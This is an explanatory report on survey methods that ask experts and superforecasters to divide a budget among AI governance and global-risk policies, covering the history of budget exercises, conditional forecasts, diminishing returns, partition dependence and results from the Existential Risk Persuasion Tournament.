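# Asking Experts and Forecasters to Allocate a Budget Across AI Governance Policies

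## What is a budget-allocation exercise, and who is asked to do it?

A budget-allocation exercise is a survey task in which people divide a fixed sum of money among competing options. Suppose a respondent has $100 million to divide among four AI policies: requiring developers to report accidents and near misses to a regulator, outside testing of new models before release, enforcement of the export rules on advanced chips, and work towards an international agreement. She gives $40 million to testing, $30 million to chip enforcement, $20 million to incident reporting and $10 million to the agreement. She may think all four are good ideas, but she can only give more to one by giving less to another, so her answer shows how she prioritizes them.

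Each of the four is an AI governance intervention, meaning a law, standard, agreement, institution or funded programme intended to change how people build or use AI. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes policymakers as having many options for reducing AI harms but no easy way to rank them. A survey that finds broad approval for most of these options gives policymakers little help in choosing among them.

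### Ways of asking

The simplest format is the one above, "Divide $100 million among these four policies," where the shares must add up to the whole. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) gives a similar exercise to AI agents. Each agent drafts a policy with a budget whose percentages must total 100, writes a few sentences weighing the priorities against each other, and then writes a second draft with different percentages. It is instructed to move at least one priority by ten points or more in most cases, if its reasoning has turned up anything new.

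A researcher can also ask for a ranking: "Put these policies in order of how much you would like $500 million to go to each." Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) did this with policies for reducing nuclear risk in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, where the money would fund attempts to get a policy implemented. They also had the same people rank the policies by how much they would like to see each one in force. The two rankings can differ, because someone may want a treaty most but believe that no amount of money will produce one.

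Rankings are quick to give, but they don't show how strongly a respondent prefers one policy to another. A respondent who would split the money 94, 3, 2 and 1 percent across four policies gives the same ranking as one who would split it 28, 26, 24 and 22 percent across the same four policies, even though the first favors one policy almost exclusively and the second is nearly indifferent.

Exchange-rate questions also measure how much more a respondent values one policy than another, but they don't involve a fixed budget. Respondents answer questions such as "How many dollars for outside testing would do as much good as one dollar for chip enforcement?" A respondent who answers three thinks a dollar does three times as much good when spent on enforcement. Researchers can also check whether the answers are consistent. Someone who values a dollar of enforcement at three dollars of testing, and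 a dollar of testing at two dollars of incident reporting, should value a dollar of enforcement at six dollars of incident reporting. If she gives a different number, at least one of her answers needs another look.

Quadratic voting is closely related to budget allocation. Respondents buy votes for options out of a fixed budget, and the total cost of the votes for an option is the square of their number, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes for one policy or five votes for each of four, so expressing a strong preference for one policy means casting fewer votes overall. *Quadratic voting in the wild* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to either a quadratic voting survey or a comparable one with conventional rating scales.

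### Rating and allocating

The conventional alternative is to ask about each option separately. In an agree/disagree survey, a respondent who strongly agrees that "Governments should require outside testing of AI models" can also strongly agree with every other statement.

Surveys about public spending have worked this way for half a century. The polling firm Roper developed one standard question in 1971, according to NORC, the survey organisation at the University of Chicago, which adopted it for its General Social Survey in 1973. Interviewers read out a list of areas, eleven in the early version, and ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) uses the answers to track American opinion over that period. The question works well for this, because a rise in "too little" answers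 for health is informative even without asking where the money would come from. It is a weaker guide to priorities, because respondents can answer "too little" for every area.

McIver and Ostrom, political scientists writing in 1976, gave a reason to expect this kind of behavior: people pay for public goods in one place and receive them in another, so anyone who values a good at all will want more of it. Hardie and Kirkley (1975), in *An Alternative Method of Assessing Preferences for Potential Government Goods*, borrow a parable to make a similar point. A government takes over the market for bread. Customers pay at one office in the morning and collect their loaves from another later in the day, and the two offices never communicate. Most people would soon stop visiting the first office. A survey has much the same problem if it asks only about what people would receive or only about what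 they would pay. The Program for Public Consultation (2018), a University of Maryland group, observes that majorities say they want a smaller deficit but rarely support higher taxes when asked about them separately.

Allocation fixes this by making respondents give less to one policy in order to give more to another. However, the answers show only how respondents value the policies relative to each other. A respondent who thinks all four AI policies are useless still has to allocate the full $100 million, so her completed form looks just like that of someone who strongly supports them. On a rating scale, she could have given all four a low score.

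Several designers have proposed or included an option to leave part of the budget unspent. Hardie and Kirkley proposed a "tax rebate" option that would return part of the budget to households. In 1982 the economists Arnold and Wyrick suggested giving every American voter 100 "expenditure points" to spread over the categories of the federal budget. According to a reply by Bolnick, their plan included a category called "Refund". Cohen, Rust and Steen (2006), in *Prevention, Crime Control or Cash?*, offered the public a rebate alongside delinquency prevention, drug treatment and police. That survey resembles the AI example because its policies are all ways to reduce one problem. To include a similar option, the AI example would need only a fifth box for unspent money.

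### Pies, poker chips and a dollar bill

Budget-allocation exercises began with ordinary citizens, before anyone applied them to global risks. In the early 1970s, a London research group called Social and Community Planning Research used a device called the Priority Evaluator. An interviewer showed each respondent pictures of local conditions at several levels of quality, each with a price. The respondent first picked the pictures closest to their current conditions, then received a token budget to buy the conditions they wanted. They had to spend all of it and could buy only one level of each condition. The interviewer then repeated the exercise with a larger or smaller budget.

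Hardie and Kirkley used a simpler version of this exercise in a study of Maryland's state parks. Each respondent played the director of the parks agency and worked a portable board with sliding panels. As the respondent pulled out a panel, a large window showed the percentage of the budget committed to one type of park, and a small window showed how many parks of that type the money would buy. The respondent was finished when the large windows added up to 100. On a similar board for AI policy, the small windows would be hard to fill in because nobody has a price list for international agreements.

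The "budget pie" also dates from the 1970s. Respondents divide a circle into slices, one for each public service, sized by its share of the money. McIver and Ostrom's 1976 paper is often a starting point for this literature, and Ebdon and Franklin (2006), in *Citizen Participation in Budgeting Theory*, cite it among the work that brought surveys of citizens' policy preferences into local government in the 1970s. Nutt-Powell and Sorrell (1978), in *A Simultaneous Preference Reporting Methodology Applied to the Nebraska Agricultural Community*, give the fullest account of the early debate among these sources and trace the pie to a 1974 discussion by Clark. Clark liked the pie but thought it ideal for some populations and "grossly improper" for others, because it relies on respondents to answer honestly and to convert money into usefulness in their heads. McIver and Ostrom asked how to tell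 whether the method worked. They tested whether the slices agree with an independent measure of the same preferences, and whether they relate to other things, such as satisfaction with local services, in the way that theory predicts.

In *A Model of Voting Behavior for Revealing Public Sector Demands*, Weisz, Denzau and Walcutt (1977) asked residents of a Tucson townhouse development to divide the local budget using 100 poker chips, each worth one percent. The chips started on a board in six piles that matched the government's current spending, and residents moved them until they had the budget they liked best. The researchers wanted the median of these budgets because, in a simple model of majority voting, it beats any alternative. They also worried that starting from the existing budget had influenced the answers. This is a fair concern about any version of the task, since people tend to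 adjust from whatever starting point they are given.

Budget-allocation exercises can confuse people even when the task is simple to describe, as Nutt-Powell and Sorrell found. They wanted visitors to farm events in Nebraska to divide a "budget dollar" among research activities for solar power. They thought the usual pie would be too confusing, so they printed a picture of a dollar bill and asked people to pencil in a level of funding for each activity, as if on a thermometer. The replies were so muddled that the researchers discarded them all and devised a pricing method for the state fair a few weeks later.

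Cities kept using the idea in other forms. Ebdon and Franklin mention budget-balancing exercises in Eugene, Oregon, and Wichita, Kansas, and argue that such simulations reveal sincere preferences because participants have to make trade-offs. The Program for Public Consultation now runs an elaborate later version, which it calls a "policymaking simulation".

### Domain experts and superforecasters

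Citizens in Tucson knew what they wanted from their taxes. But wanting a policy to work is no evidence that it will, so researchers who study which policies would do most to prevent a nuclear war or an AI disaster have turned to experts and forecasters, who are better placed to judge.

A domain expert is a respondent chosen for knowledge of the subject. Williams and colleagues required five years' work in or around nuclear weapons policy, or two years for people with a master's or doctorate in a related subject. They found candidates through professional networks, staff pages and the author lists of reports. They also asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree, which helps guard against recruiting from only one school of thought. They emailed 514 people directly. In all, 239 people registered an interest, 171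 met the requirements, and 110 completed the first of two surveys. The panel therefore includes only qualified people who were willing to spend several hours taking part.

Superforecasters are generalists who qualify by their record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of volunteers in it, who put probabilities on geopolitical and economic events. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and Mellers picked the top 2 percent, who consistently outperformed the rest, and put them into teams to sharpen one another's judgement. Williams and colleagues invited people from this group, or people with equivalent results in later exercises by the company Good Judgment.

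Experts know the subject, including details such as what a test ban covers or which governments have refused one before and why. But their credentials don't show that their probabilities are accurate, because few of them have had a long run of forecasts checked against events. Superforecasters have often been right on many subjects, but they may be new to the policy in question. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the evidence for superforecasters' sustained accuracy comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, a much shorter range than a forecast about a catastrophe by 2045.

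So there is a case for asking both groups. One hope is that they will learn from each other, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes as the plan behind the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought experts and superforecasters together for the XPT in 2022 to argue about global risks, with prizes for accuracy. The comparison is useful even when nobody changes their mind. If two groups with such different weaknesses favour the same policy, the result is harder to attribute to professional loyalty or ignorance of the field.

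### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Budget shares show what respondents favour, but not why. To learn why, researchers also ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. For example, "How likely is a nuclear catastrophe by 2045?" asks for an ordinary forecast, and adding "if all nuclear-armed states join a secure crisis communications network" makes it conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts among its main lines of work, as a way to find the most promising policies.

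Two such forecasts give a relative risk:

relative risk = probability of the catastrophe with the policy ÷ probability without it

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 4% without mandatory outside testing and 3% with it. The relative risk is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, which means testing cuts the risk by a quarter. A less worried respondent who goes from 0.4% to 0.3% has the same relative risk, but thinks testing removes only a tenth as much danger. Relative risk is useful because it separates disagreement about how well a policy works from disagreement about how much danger it removes.

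It can also go above 1, when a respondent thinks a policy would make matters worse. This is a realistic possibility because Williams and colleagues' list included both a smaller and a larger role for low-yield weapons in American nuclear planning, and hardly anyone could think both would help. A budget share cannot fall below zero, so a harmful policy and a useless one both get nothing in an allocation.

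Conditional forecasts can mix a policy's effect with the conditions that made the policy possible. If Washington and Moscow sign an arms control treaty, the risk of war may fall because the treaty limits weapons, but it may also be lower because governments able to sign a treaty are probably already on better terms. Williams and colleagues rightly told respondents to count only the treaty's effect. This is difficult because respondents have to imagine the treaty without the improvement in relations that would normally come before it. The true answers won't be known for decades, so the researchers also used reciprocal scoring, in which respondents earn credit for predicting other people's forecasts.

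They also asked how likely it was that action to implement each policy would begin within three years, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting the policy implemented. A respondent can think a policy would halve the risk and still rank it last for funding if she believes the $500 million wouldn't change the chance of action beginning.

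## What does a share of the budget say about a policy?

The respondent who gave 40% of her $100 million to outside testing may think testing would prevent a great deal of harm, or that it is the policy a campaign is most likely to get adopted. She may think the other three policies already have plenty of money behind them. She may also have had no strong views and simply entered a plausible number for each policy. Any of these could explain the 40%, so interpreting it requires some idea of how a person with consistent beliefs would divide the money.

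### The value of funding a policy

Go back to the respondent who thinks mandatory outside testing would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 4% to 3%. If her money were certain to bring the policy about, it would remove one percentage point of risk. It isn't certain, though, and the policy might also happen without her. Say she thinks legislators have a 20% chance of adopting it anyway, and a 30% chance if a campaign gets $100 million. The campaign then makes the difference in one case out of ten, so she should expect it to remove a tenth of a point. In general:

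value of funding a policy = p × (q with funding − q without funding) × (1 − RR)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, q is the chance of adoption and RR is the relative risk. For the testing campaign that comes to 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.001.

Williams and colleagues asked their nuclear respondents for every term in this formula. They also told respondents to consider each policy's effect, its chance of adoption and the difference the money would make when ranking policies for funding. If funding raises one policy's chance of adoption from 90% to 91%, it is worth a tenth as much as funding that raises an equally effective policy's chance from 20% to 30%. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a respondent thinks a policy is bad.

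It is easy to get p slightly wrong. Williams and colleagues compared the risk under each policy with the respondent's unconditional forecast, which already includes some chance that the policy is adopted. The respondent above, who gives testing a 20% chance of adoption, would give an unconditional risk of 3.8% (four-fifths of 4% plus a fifth of 3%). Measured from that figure, testing removes 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of 1. The shortfall is a fifth, the same as the chance of adoption. For a policy with a 5% chance of adoption, it would be only a twentieth, so this comparison slightly undervalues the policies most likely to be adopted anyway.

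The formula also calculates each policy's value separately. Two policies that each cut a risk by a quarter will together cut it by 44%, not 50%, if they work independently, because the second can only reduce the risk left after the first. If the policies duplicate each other, the second may add almost nothing.

### When the size of the danger cancels out

The less worried respondent, who expects testing to cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.3%, might agree with the worried one about everything else. Suppose both think that an international treaty would halve the risk, and that a $100 million campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 2% to 4%. For the worried respondent, the testing campaign would then remove 0.1 percentage points of risk and the treaty campaign 0.04. For the less worried one, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.004. Both should therefore value the testing campaign two and a half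 times as highly as the treaty campaign.

This happens because p multiplies the value of every policy on the list. Dividing one value by another leaves

[(q with funding − q without funding) × (1 − RR) for testing] ÷ [the same for the treaty]

and p is gone. Evenly spread scepticism drops out too: someone who thinks every policy is half as effective as her neighbour does will rank them the same way. Two groups can therefore disagree widely about how much danger there is and still agree on where to put the money. In the nuclear study the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%, yet both groups had the same two favourites.

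The level of risk cancels out of the arithmetic, but people's reasons for being worried can still affect their shares. Someone who puts the risk at 4% because she expects AI systems to escape their developers' control will probably judge the benefit of chip enforcement differently from someone who mostly fears terrorists using the systems, so their relative risks and rankings differ. The level of risk does matter if the form has a fifth box for unspent money. A refund is worth the same to a household whether the chance of a catastrophe is 4% or 0.4%, but the policies are worth a tenth as much at 0.4%, so the less worried respondent has more reason to leave money unspent.

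When the money goes to different risks, p doesn't cancel either, because each risk has its own p. Suppose an AI policy would cut AI risk by a tenth, a pandemic policy would cut pandemic risk by half, and both are equally likely to be adopted. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% and pandemic risk at 1% expects the AI policy to remove 1 percentage point of risk and the pandemic policy 0.5, so they rank the AI policy first. Someone who puts both risks at 1% expects reductions of 0.1 and 0.5 points, so they rank the pandemic policy first, even though they agree with the first person about what each policy does.

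### Campaign money and the cost to everyone else

In the nuclear study, the $500 million represents the cost of campaigning for policies. It would not pay for encrypted lines between heads of government, or for engineers to search a country's launch systems for ways a missile could go off by accident. A policy's cost to society is separate, and can be far larger or smaller than the cost of campaigning for it. For example, a few million dollars of legal work and lobbying might win a testing law that costs developers billions in delayed releases.

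The formula has no term for that second cost. Adding one means putting a money value on the harm a catastrophe would do, here called L, and on the cost the policy imposes, called C:

net value = (q with funding − q without funding) × [p × (1 − RR) × L − C]

With C in the formula, the level of risk no longer cancels out. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, a testing law would cost society $20 billion, and an incident-reporting rule would cost $1 billion and cut the risk by a twentieth. For the worried respondent, testing prevents $100 billion of expected harm and reporting prevents $20 billion, so their net benefits are $80 billion and $19 billion. For the less worried respondent, they prevent only $10 billion and $2 billion. Reporting then has a net benefit of $1 billion, but testing has a net loss of $10 billion, so she ought to pay to stop the testing law. It therefore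 matters a good deal whether respondents consider these costs when they allocate. Williams and colleagues' instructions for the funding ranking didn't list them, although respondents could have considered them unprompted.

Money can also pay for running an existing policy. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so the chance of adoption is 100% with or without a grant for enforcement. The grant would pay for inspectors to improve how well the rule is enforced. The grant's value is p times the fall in relative risk between a badly enforced rule and a well enforced one.

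A form that says "divide $100 million among these four policies" leaves the respondent to decide what the money buys. She may well assume it pays for inspectors' salaries under one policy and diplomats' travel under another. Hardie and Kirkley's parks survey didn't have this problem, because the money bought parks. For AI policies, the simplest fix is probably to follow the nuclear study and have all the money go to campaigns, so that the chip option would fund a campaign for a bigger enforcement budget. The drawback is that respondents would then have to judge each campaign's political prospects as well as the policy itself.

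### Why people with the same beliefs can give different shares

How to divide the money depends on both what each policy is worth and how quickly its benefits diminish as it gets more money.

Suppose a respondent gives three policies strengths of 3, 2 and 1, where strength multiplies the good that a given sum of money does. If returns are constant, the last dollar spent on a policy does as much good as the first. She should then put 100% of the budget on the strongest policy, because each dollar she moves to the second strongest does only two-thirds as much good.

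If returns diminish, she should move money around until the last dollar does equal good in every box. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the money adds the same benefit, so the good done by the last dollar is the policy's strength divided by the amount it already has. The amounts must therefore be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the same as the strengths. Under square-root returns, quadrupling the money doubles the benefit. The good done by the last dollar then falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount, so the amounts must be in the ratio of the squared strengths, 9 to 4 to 1.

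| How benefits grow with money | Strength 3 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (constant returns) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With the square root | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| With the logarithm | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Every row of the table assumes the same beliefs about the three policies. Inferring beliefs from an allocation is a bigger problem, because different beliefs can produce the same allocation. A respondent who allocates 64, 29 and 7 percent might think the first policy is three times as strong as the last and assume square-root returns, or she might think it is nine times as strong and assume logarithmic returns. A researcher who sees only the percentages can't tell which she believes.

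The order of the policies is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them because it is the same under any of these curves, as long as all the policies share one. But an incident-reporting rule, for example, might need only $5 million of campaigning and gain nothing from more. A sensible respondent would then give it 5% of her $100 million, perhaps the smallest share on the form, even though it could be the last policy she would agree to cut.

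In *Part 4* of a series of posts on how to prioritise research, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that a logarithmic curve is realistic. He had already reached that result for a single problem of unknown difficulty, and it might hold for a law too. Someone who has no idea whether passing a law will take $1 million, $10 million or $100 million might think each doubling of the budget equally likely to be the one that gets it passed. Going from $1 million to $2 million costs $1 million, while going from $50 million to $100 million costs $50 million for the same added chance. Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument to whole areas with many unrelated problems, and gave lobbying for a range of related policy changes as an example.

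It's a reasonable default, but his supporting data come from areas like drug approvals and the history of research, which are very different from getting a bill through a legislature. For some policies, returns surely increase until spending reaches a threshold. An agreement among eight governments may achieve little if only seven sign, and a campaign too small to hire anyone may achieve nothing. When policies have thresholds like these, a respondent who spreads her money thinly has chosen close to the worst allocation available.

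A survey could ask about this directly, with a question such as "How much more would the testing campaign achieve with $80 million than with $40 million?" The answer is "twice as much" under constant returns and "about 1.4 times as much" under square-root returns. Repeating the exercise with a bigger budget, as the Priority Evaluator's interviewers did in the 1970s, would reveal thresholds and policies that run out of uses for money, but it would not distinguish between the curves in the table, since each gives the same percentages at any budget.

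Another way around the problem is to ask respondents for their underlying beliefs and calculate the budget shares from those. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has piloted something like this with proposals for new research organisations in the life sciences. Its reviewers predict how likely a proposal's different outcomes are and how valuable each would be, instead of grading the proposal. The organisers can later check at least some of those predictions, which nobody can do with a budget share.

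### Money that is already there

Because of diminishing returns, it also matters what others are already spending. An absolute allocation is how a respondent would divide a whole budget if nothing were yet being spent on any of the policies. A marginal allocation is how she would spend additional money, given what each policy already receives. The same person can give completely different answers to the two questions without changing her beliefs.

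In the earlier example, the policies had strengths of 3, 2 and 1 with logarithmic returns. If funders already spend $60 million on the first policy, $10 million on the second and $5 million on the third, and the respondent has another $25 million to give, she would ideally divide the $100 million total into $50 million, $33 million and $17 million. But the first policy already has more than $50 million, and she can't take any back. So she gives it nothing and divides her money between the other two, about $17 million to the second and $8 million to the third. Her absolute allocation is 50, 33 and 17 percent, but her marginal allocation is 0, 67 and 33 percent, even though she considers the first policy the strongest.

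The nuclear study's funding question was marginal, since the $500 million came on top of existing campaigns. The Tucson residents made an absolute allocation, since they could move every poker chip on the board. The General Social Survey's spending question is also marginal, but it measures only the direction of the change people want. For AI policy, a marginal question is usually more useful to a funder, who controls only their own grant. It is also harder to answer, because respondents need to know roughly who is paying for what. If the form doesn't include those figures, some respondents will guess them and others will answer the absolute question.

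### The habit of dividing evenly

A respondent who spreads her money over all four boxes may have thought about diminishing returns. She may instead have done so because people tend to give something to everything on a list.

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, showed that some American savers use a "1/n strategy", dividing their contributions evenly among all the funds their plan offers. If the plan offers many share funds and few bond funds, these savers hold mostly shares, however much risk they want to take. Huberman and Jiang (2006) qualified this in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*. Even splits were also very common in their records, but savers made them among the funds they had picked, often only a handful. This can be sensible, because someone who has narrowed twenty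 funds to three and can't tell which is best has no reason to favour one of them. A split is suspect when the total given to one type of fund changes although only the list of funds on offer has changed.

Psychologists call that pattern partition dependence. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among applicants by family income. Half the students saw a form with five boxes for incomes up to $75,000 and one box for everything above. The other half saw one box for incomes up to $75,000 and five above it. Families with incomes up to $75,000 got 95.9% of the aid with the first form and 47.7% with the second.

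Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, where students had been protesting about admissions and aid. People with strong views should be harder to sway, so this was a demanding test of the effect. The 121 participants advised on how to divide a budget of $42.6 million and were told they could put 0% or 100% in any box. Families earning under $75,000 got 94.7% on one form and 49.4% on the other. An even split across the boxes would have given them 83% and 17%. The students evidently did want to favour poorer families, since they gave them more than an even split on both forms, but the difference between the forms was still two-thirds as large as even splitting would have produced. Students who received aid were just as susceptible to the effect.

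Xing and colleagues then showed 98 new participants both forms side by side and had them use the last digit of their student number to find out which one to fill in. Everyone could now see that the brackets were arbitrary, but the results, 93.0% and 51.7%, were hardly any improvement. Budget exercises can also produce unusable answers. Across the experiments, the researchers had to discard 27 of about 260 forms because the percentages didn't add up to 100.

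A respondent who divides a budget evenly among four AI policies gives each 25%. Suppose the survey's designer replaces one of them, "outside testing", with three options: tests of hacking ability, tests of help with biological weapons, and tests of whether a model resists its operators' control. An even split among the six options gives each about 17%, so testing's total share rises from 25% to 50% even though the respondent's opinion of testing hasn't changed. Advocates of testing could present that 50% as strong support from experts, and an opponent could have halved it by merging the three options.

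Real respondents seldom split a budget exactly evenly, but participants in a charity study by Fox and colleagues came close. They divided a donation among one international fund and four local ones. When all five were in a single list, the international fund got 21%, compared with 20% under an even split. When participants first divided the money between "international" and "local", and then divided the local part among the four funds, the international fund got 55%, compared with 50% under an even split.

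Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, reran three of the original studies with 607 Americans recruited online. The financial aid result held up well, with a gap between the two forms of 2.1 standard deviations, down from 3.5 but still very large. In the charity study the gap fell from 1.3 standard deviations to 0.4, a modest but real effect. One reviewer of the plans for that replication, in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), suspected that many people misunderstand the two-step charity task and don't realise that the second 100% is a part of the first. That would distort the division among local funds more than the international share, which people give in the first step. Xing and colleagues also mention that an experiment in which people picked sweets from differently arranged bowls failed to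 replicate in three attempts, so the way options are grouped seems to affect budgets on paper more than choices of snacks.

Fox and colleagues thought experts would be less influenced by how the options are grouped, because in a study of wine choices, people with more experience of wine depended less on the grouping. Li found no such difference. The same reviewer had also objected that the number of bottles someone buys is a poor measure of expertise. The original result was therefore weak evidence that experts do better, and the failure to repeat it doesn't prove that a specialist in AI regulation would be as suggestible as a student. None of the participants in these experiments were allocating money in a field they worked in.

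Asking for a ranking or a single favourite, which can't be split evenly, may not avoid the problem. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein showed 299 people menus of six items, with three on separate lines and three sharing a fourth line, and asked for one choice. An animal charity was chosen by 85% of people when the animal charities had separate lines, but by 53% when they shared a line and the environmental charities had separate ones. Across four kinds of menu, the average difference was 36 percentage points. Later experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people were treating the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. Respondents to a policy survey could do the same. If a research institute lists three kinds of testing and one kind of treaty, they might suppose that people who know the field consider testing more important.

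In a 2025 study, Ding and Feldman found that the way a question divides up the possibilities also shifts people's estimates of how likely they are. The effects were weaker than in the original work, and FORRT's catalogue of replications, which covers the study in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, scores the outcome as mixed. A question about one policy and one catastrophe should be less affected than a long list of options, because it doesn't ask people to divide anything among several options.

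People may split a budget evenly because it seems fair. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* proposes that people judge a distribution by comparing it with an equal split between the groups they see, and pay too little attention to the groups' sizes. Experts may similarly give an international agreement and a reporting form for accidents similar shares because each is listed as one option, even though the two policies differ greatly in size. An even split can also be deliberate. According to *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, companies tilt their capital towards fairly even distributions across divisions, which works as a credible signal from top management. Similarly, an expert might give a rival policy 15% out of courtesy to colleagues, in which case the share is weak evidence of what she thinks the policy would achieve.

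Researchers can test whether respondents spread their money out of habit or because they expect diminishing returns by randomising how the list is divided. Half the respondents see testing as one box, and half see it as three. If people spread their money because they think the testing campaign would run out of good uses for it, the total for testing should be about the same in both groups. If the total is higher in the group that sees three boxes, the difference measures how much the layout contributed.

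### Three risks and $100 million

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes the experiment closest to this report's subject. Participants played the director of an organisation working to prevent human extinction, and divided $100 million among three independent dangers. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of them would cause a disaster. For each danger, they read how likely the disaster was and how far that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. The task made clear that returns were constant, so each dollar spent on a danger lowered its chance by the same amount.

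Even with constant returns, it can be best to split the budget among several dangers, because humanity has to survive all of them and its overall chance of survival is the separate chances multiplied together. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6% (9% of 40%), while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% of 80%). The gain of five points helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the gain of forty points only doubles the second.

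The solution depends on a ratio for each risk, called complacency: the current chance of survival divided by the amount the whole budget would add to it. The lower the ratio, the more money the risk deserves. If the two improvements in the example are what the full budget would buy, the ratios are 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and 40 ÷ 40, or 1. If the whole budget counts as 1, the best plan divides it so that the ratio plus the spending is equal for both risks. The first risk gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.4, since both then reach 1.4. The chance of surviving both risks rises to 7% of 56%, or 3.92%, which is better than either all-or-nothing plan. A 50–50 split would do almost as well in this example, at 3.90%.

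In the first experiment, the 783 Americans who passed the attention check each worked through six of 120 such problems. They gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but gave much too little weight to how bad the odds already were. When Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the answers, participants were about four-fifths as sensitive to what money could achieve as the best allocations required, and about a quarter as sensitive to the existing odds. They also spread their money too evenly. On an index of evenness where three equal shares would score 1.10, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Elga and colleagues describe this as a bias in the mean allocations. That calls for some caution, because averaging people who each favour a different risk produces a more even budget than any of them chose.

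A second experiment changed the wording. One group of 797 read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which did most of the calculation for them. Neither version helped. The allocations correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those from the first experiment, which is evidence that the wording made little difference. In the group shown the extra factor, 59% of participants failed the attention check, up from about a third. Elga and colleagues also report a test in which average allocations did not differ at all between versions, but that test is uninformative because three shares that add up to 100% always average a third.

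The odds of survival in these problems were extremely low, which affects how much to conclude from the results. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who try to make their donations do the most good, a commenter on a post by Elga calculated that the chance of survival in one example started at 0.08%. If humanity's actual chances are close to 100%, the commenter argued, the reductions in risk more or less add up, and all the money should go to whichever option removes the most risk per dollar. The study's formula gives the same result. Suppose the full budget would cut a 2% danger by 0.5 points or a 1% danger by 0.4 points. The ratios are then 196 and about 248, a gap far too wide for a budget of 1 to close, so the first danger gets everything. For people who put AI risk at a few percent, the only good reason to spread their money is therefore diminishing returns.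 Elga and colleagues left these out to keep the problem tractable, though they acknowledge that real returns usually diminish. Participants used to diminishing returns may have spread their money in the task out of habit.

Elga and colleagues end by suggesting that decision makers could choose among complete allocation profiles, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of comparing options one by one. For the two catastrophes above, the choice would be between "60–40, survival 3.92%", "everything on the first, 3.6%" and "everything on the second, 3.2%". They did not test this, as participants in all three versions of their task filled in the amounts risk by risk. It would very likely improve people's choices, since picking the highest number is easy. But somebody has to calculate the labels first, and for AI policies that requires the numbers that a survey of experts and forecasters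 is meant to estimate.

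## How did experts and superforecasters divide money among global risks?

In the experiment with three risks, participants read the odds of each disaster before they allocated any money. Nobody can look up the odds of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so anyone dividing real money among such risks has to estimate them first. Participants in the XPT spent months forecasting global risks, and in surveys at the start and the end they also divided money and researchers among those risks. This lets readers compare what participants would fund with what they expected to happen.

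### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the two numbers. That must be a mistake, because according to the same write-up, 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed their numbers, and wrote a shared page of the best arguments for high and low forecasts. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the forecasts of both groups.

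The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median for the top fifth on reciprocal scoring was 0.088%. Among the AI experts, it fell from 3% to 0.24%, although their top fifth was only five people. Hadshar points out that high scores may reflect familiarity with other superforecasters rather than better forecasting. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

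The persuasion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One participant recalled in the comments that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that they knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames.

### Two rankings of the same risks

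The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The distinction turns out to matter a great deal for the budget questions. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the AI row coming from AI experts and the nuclear row from nuclear experts:

| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
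|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
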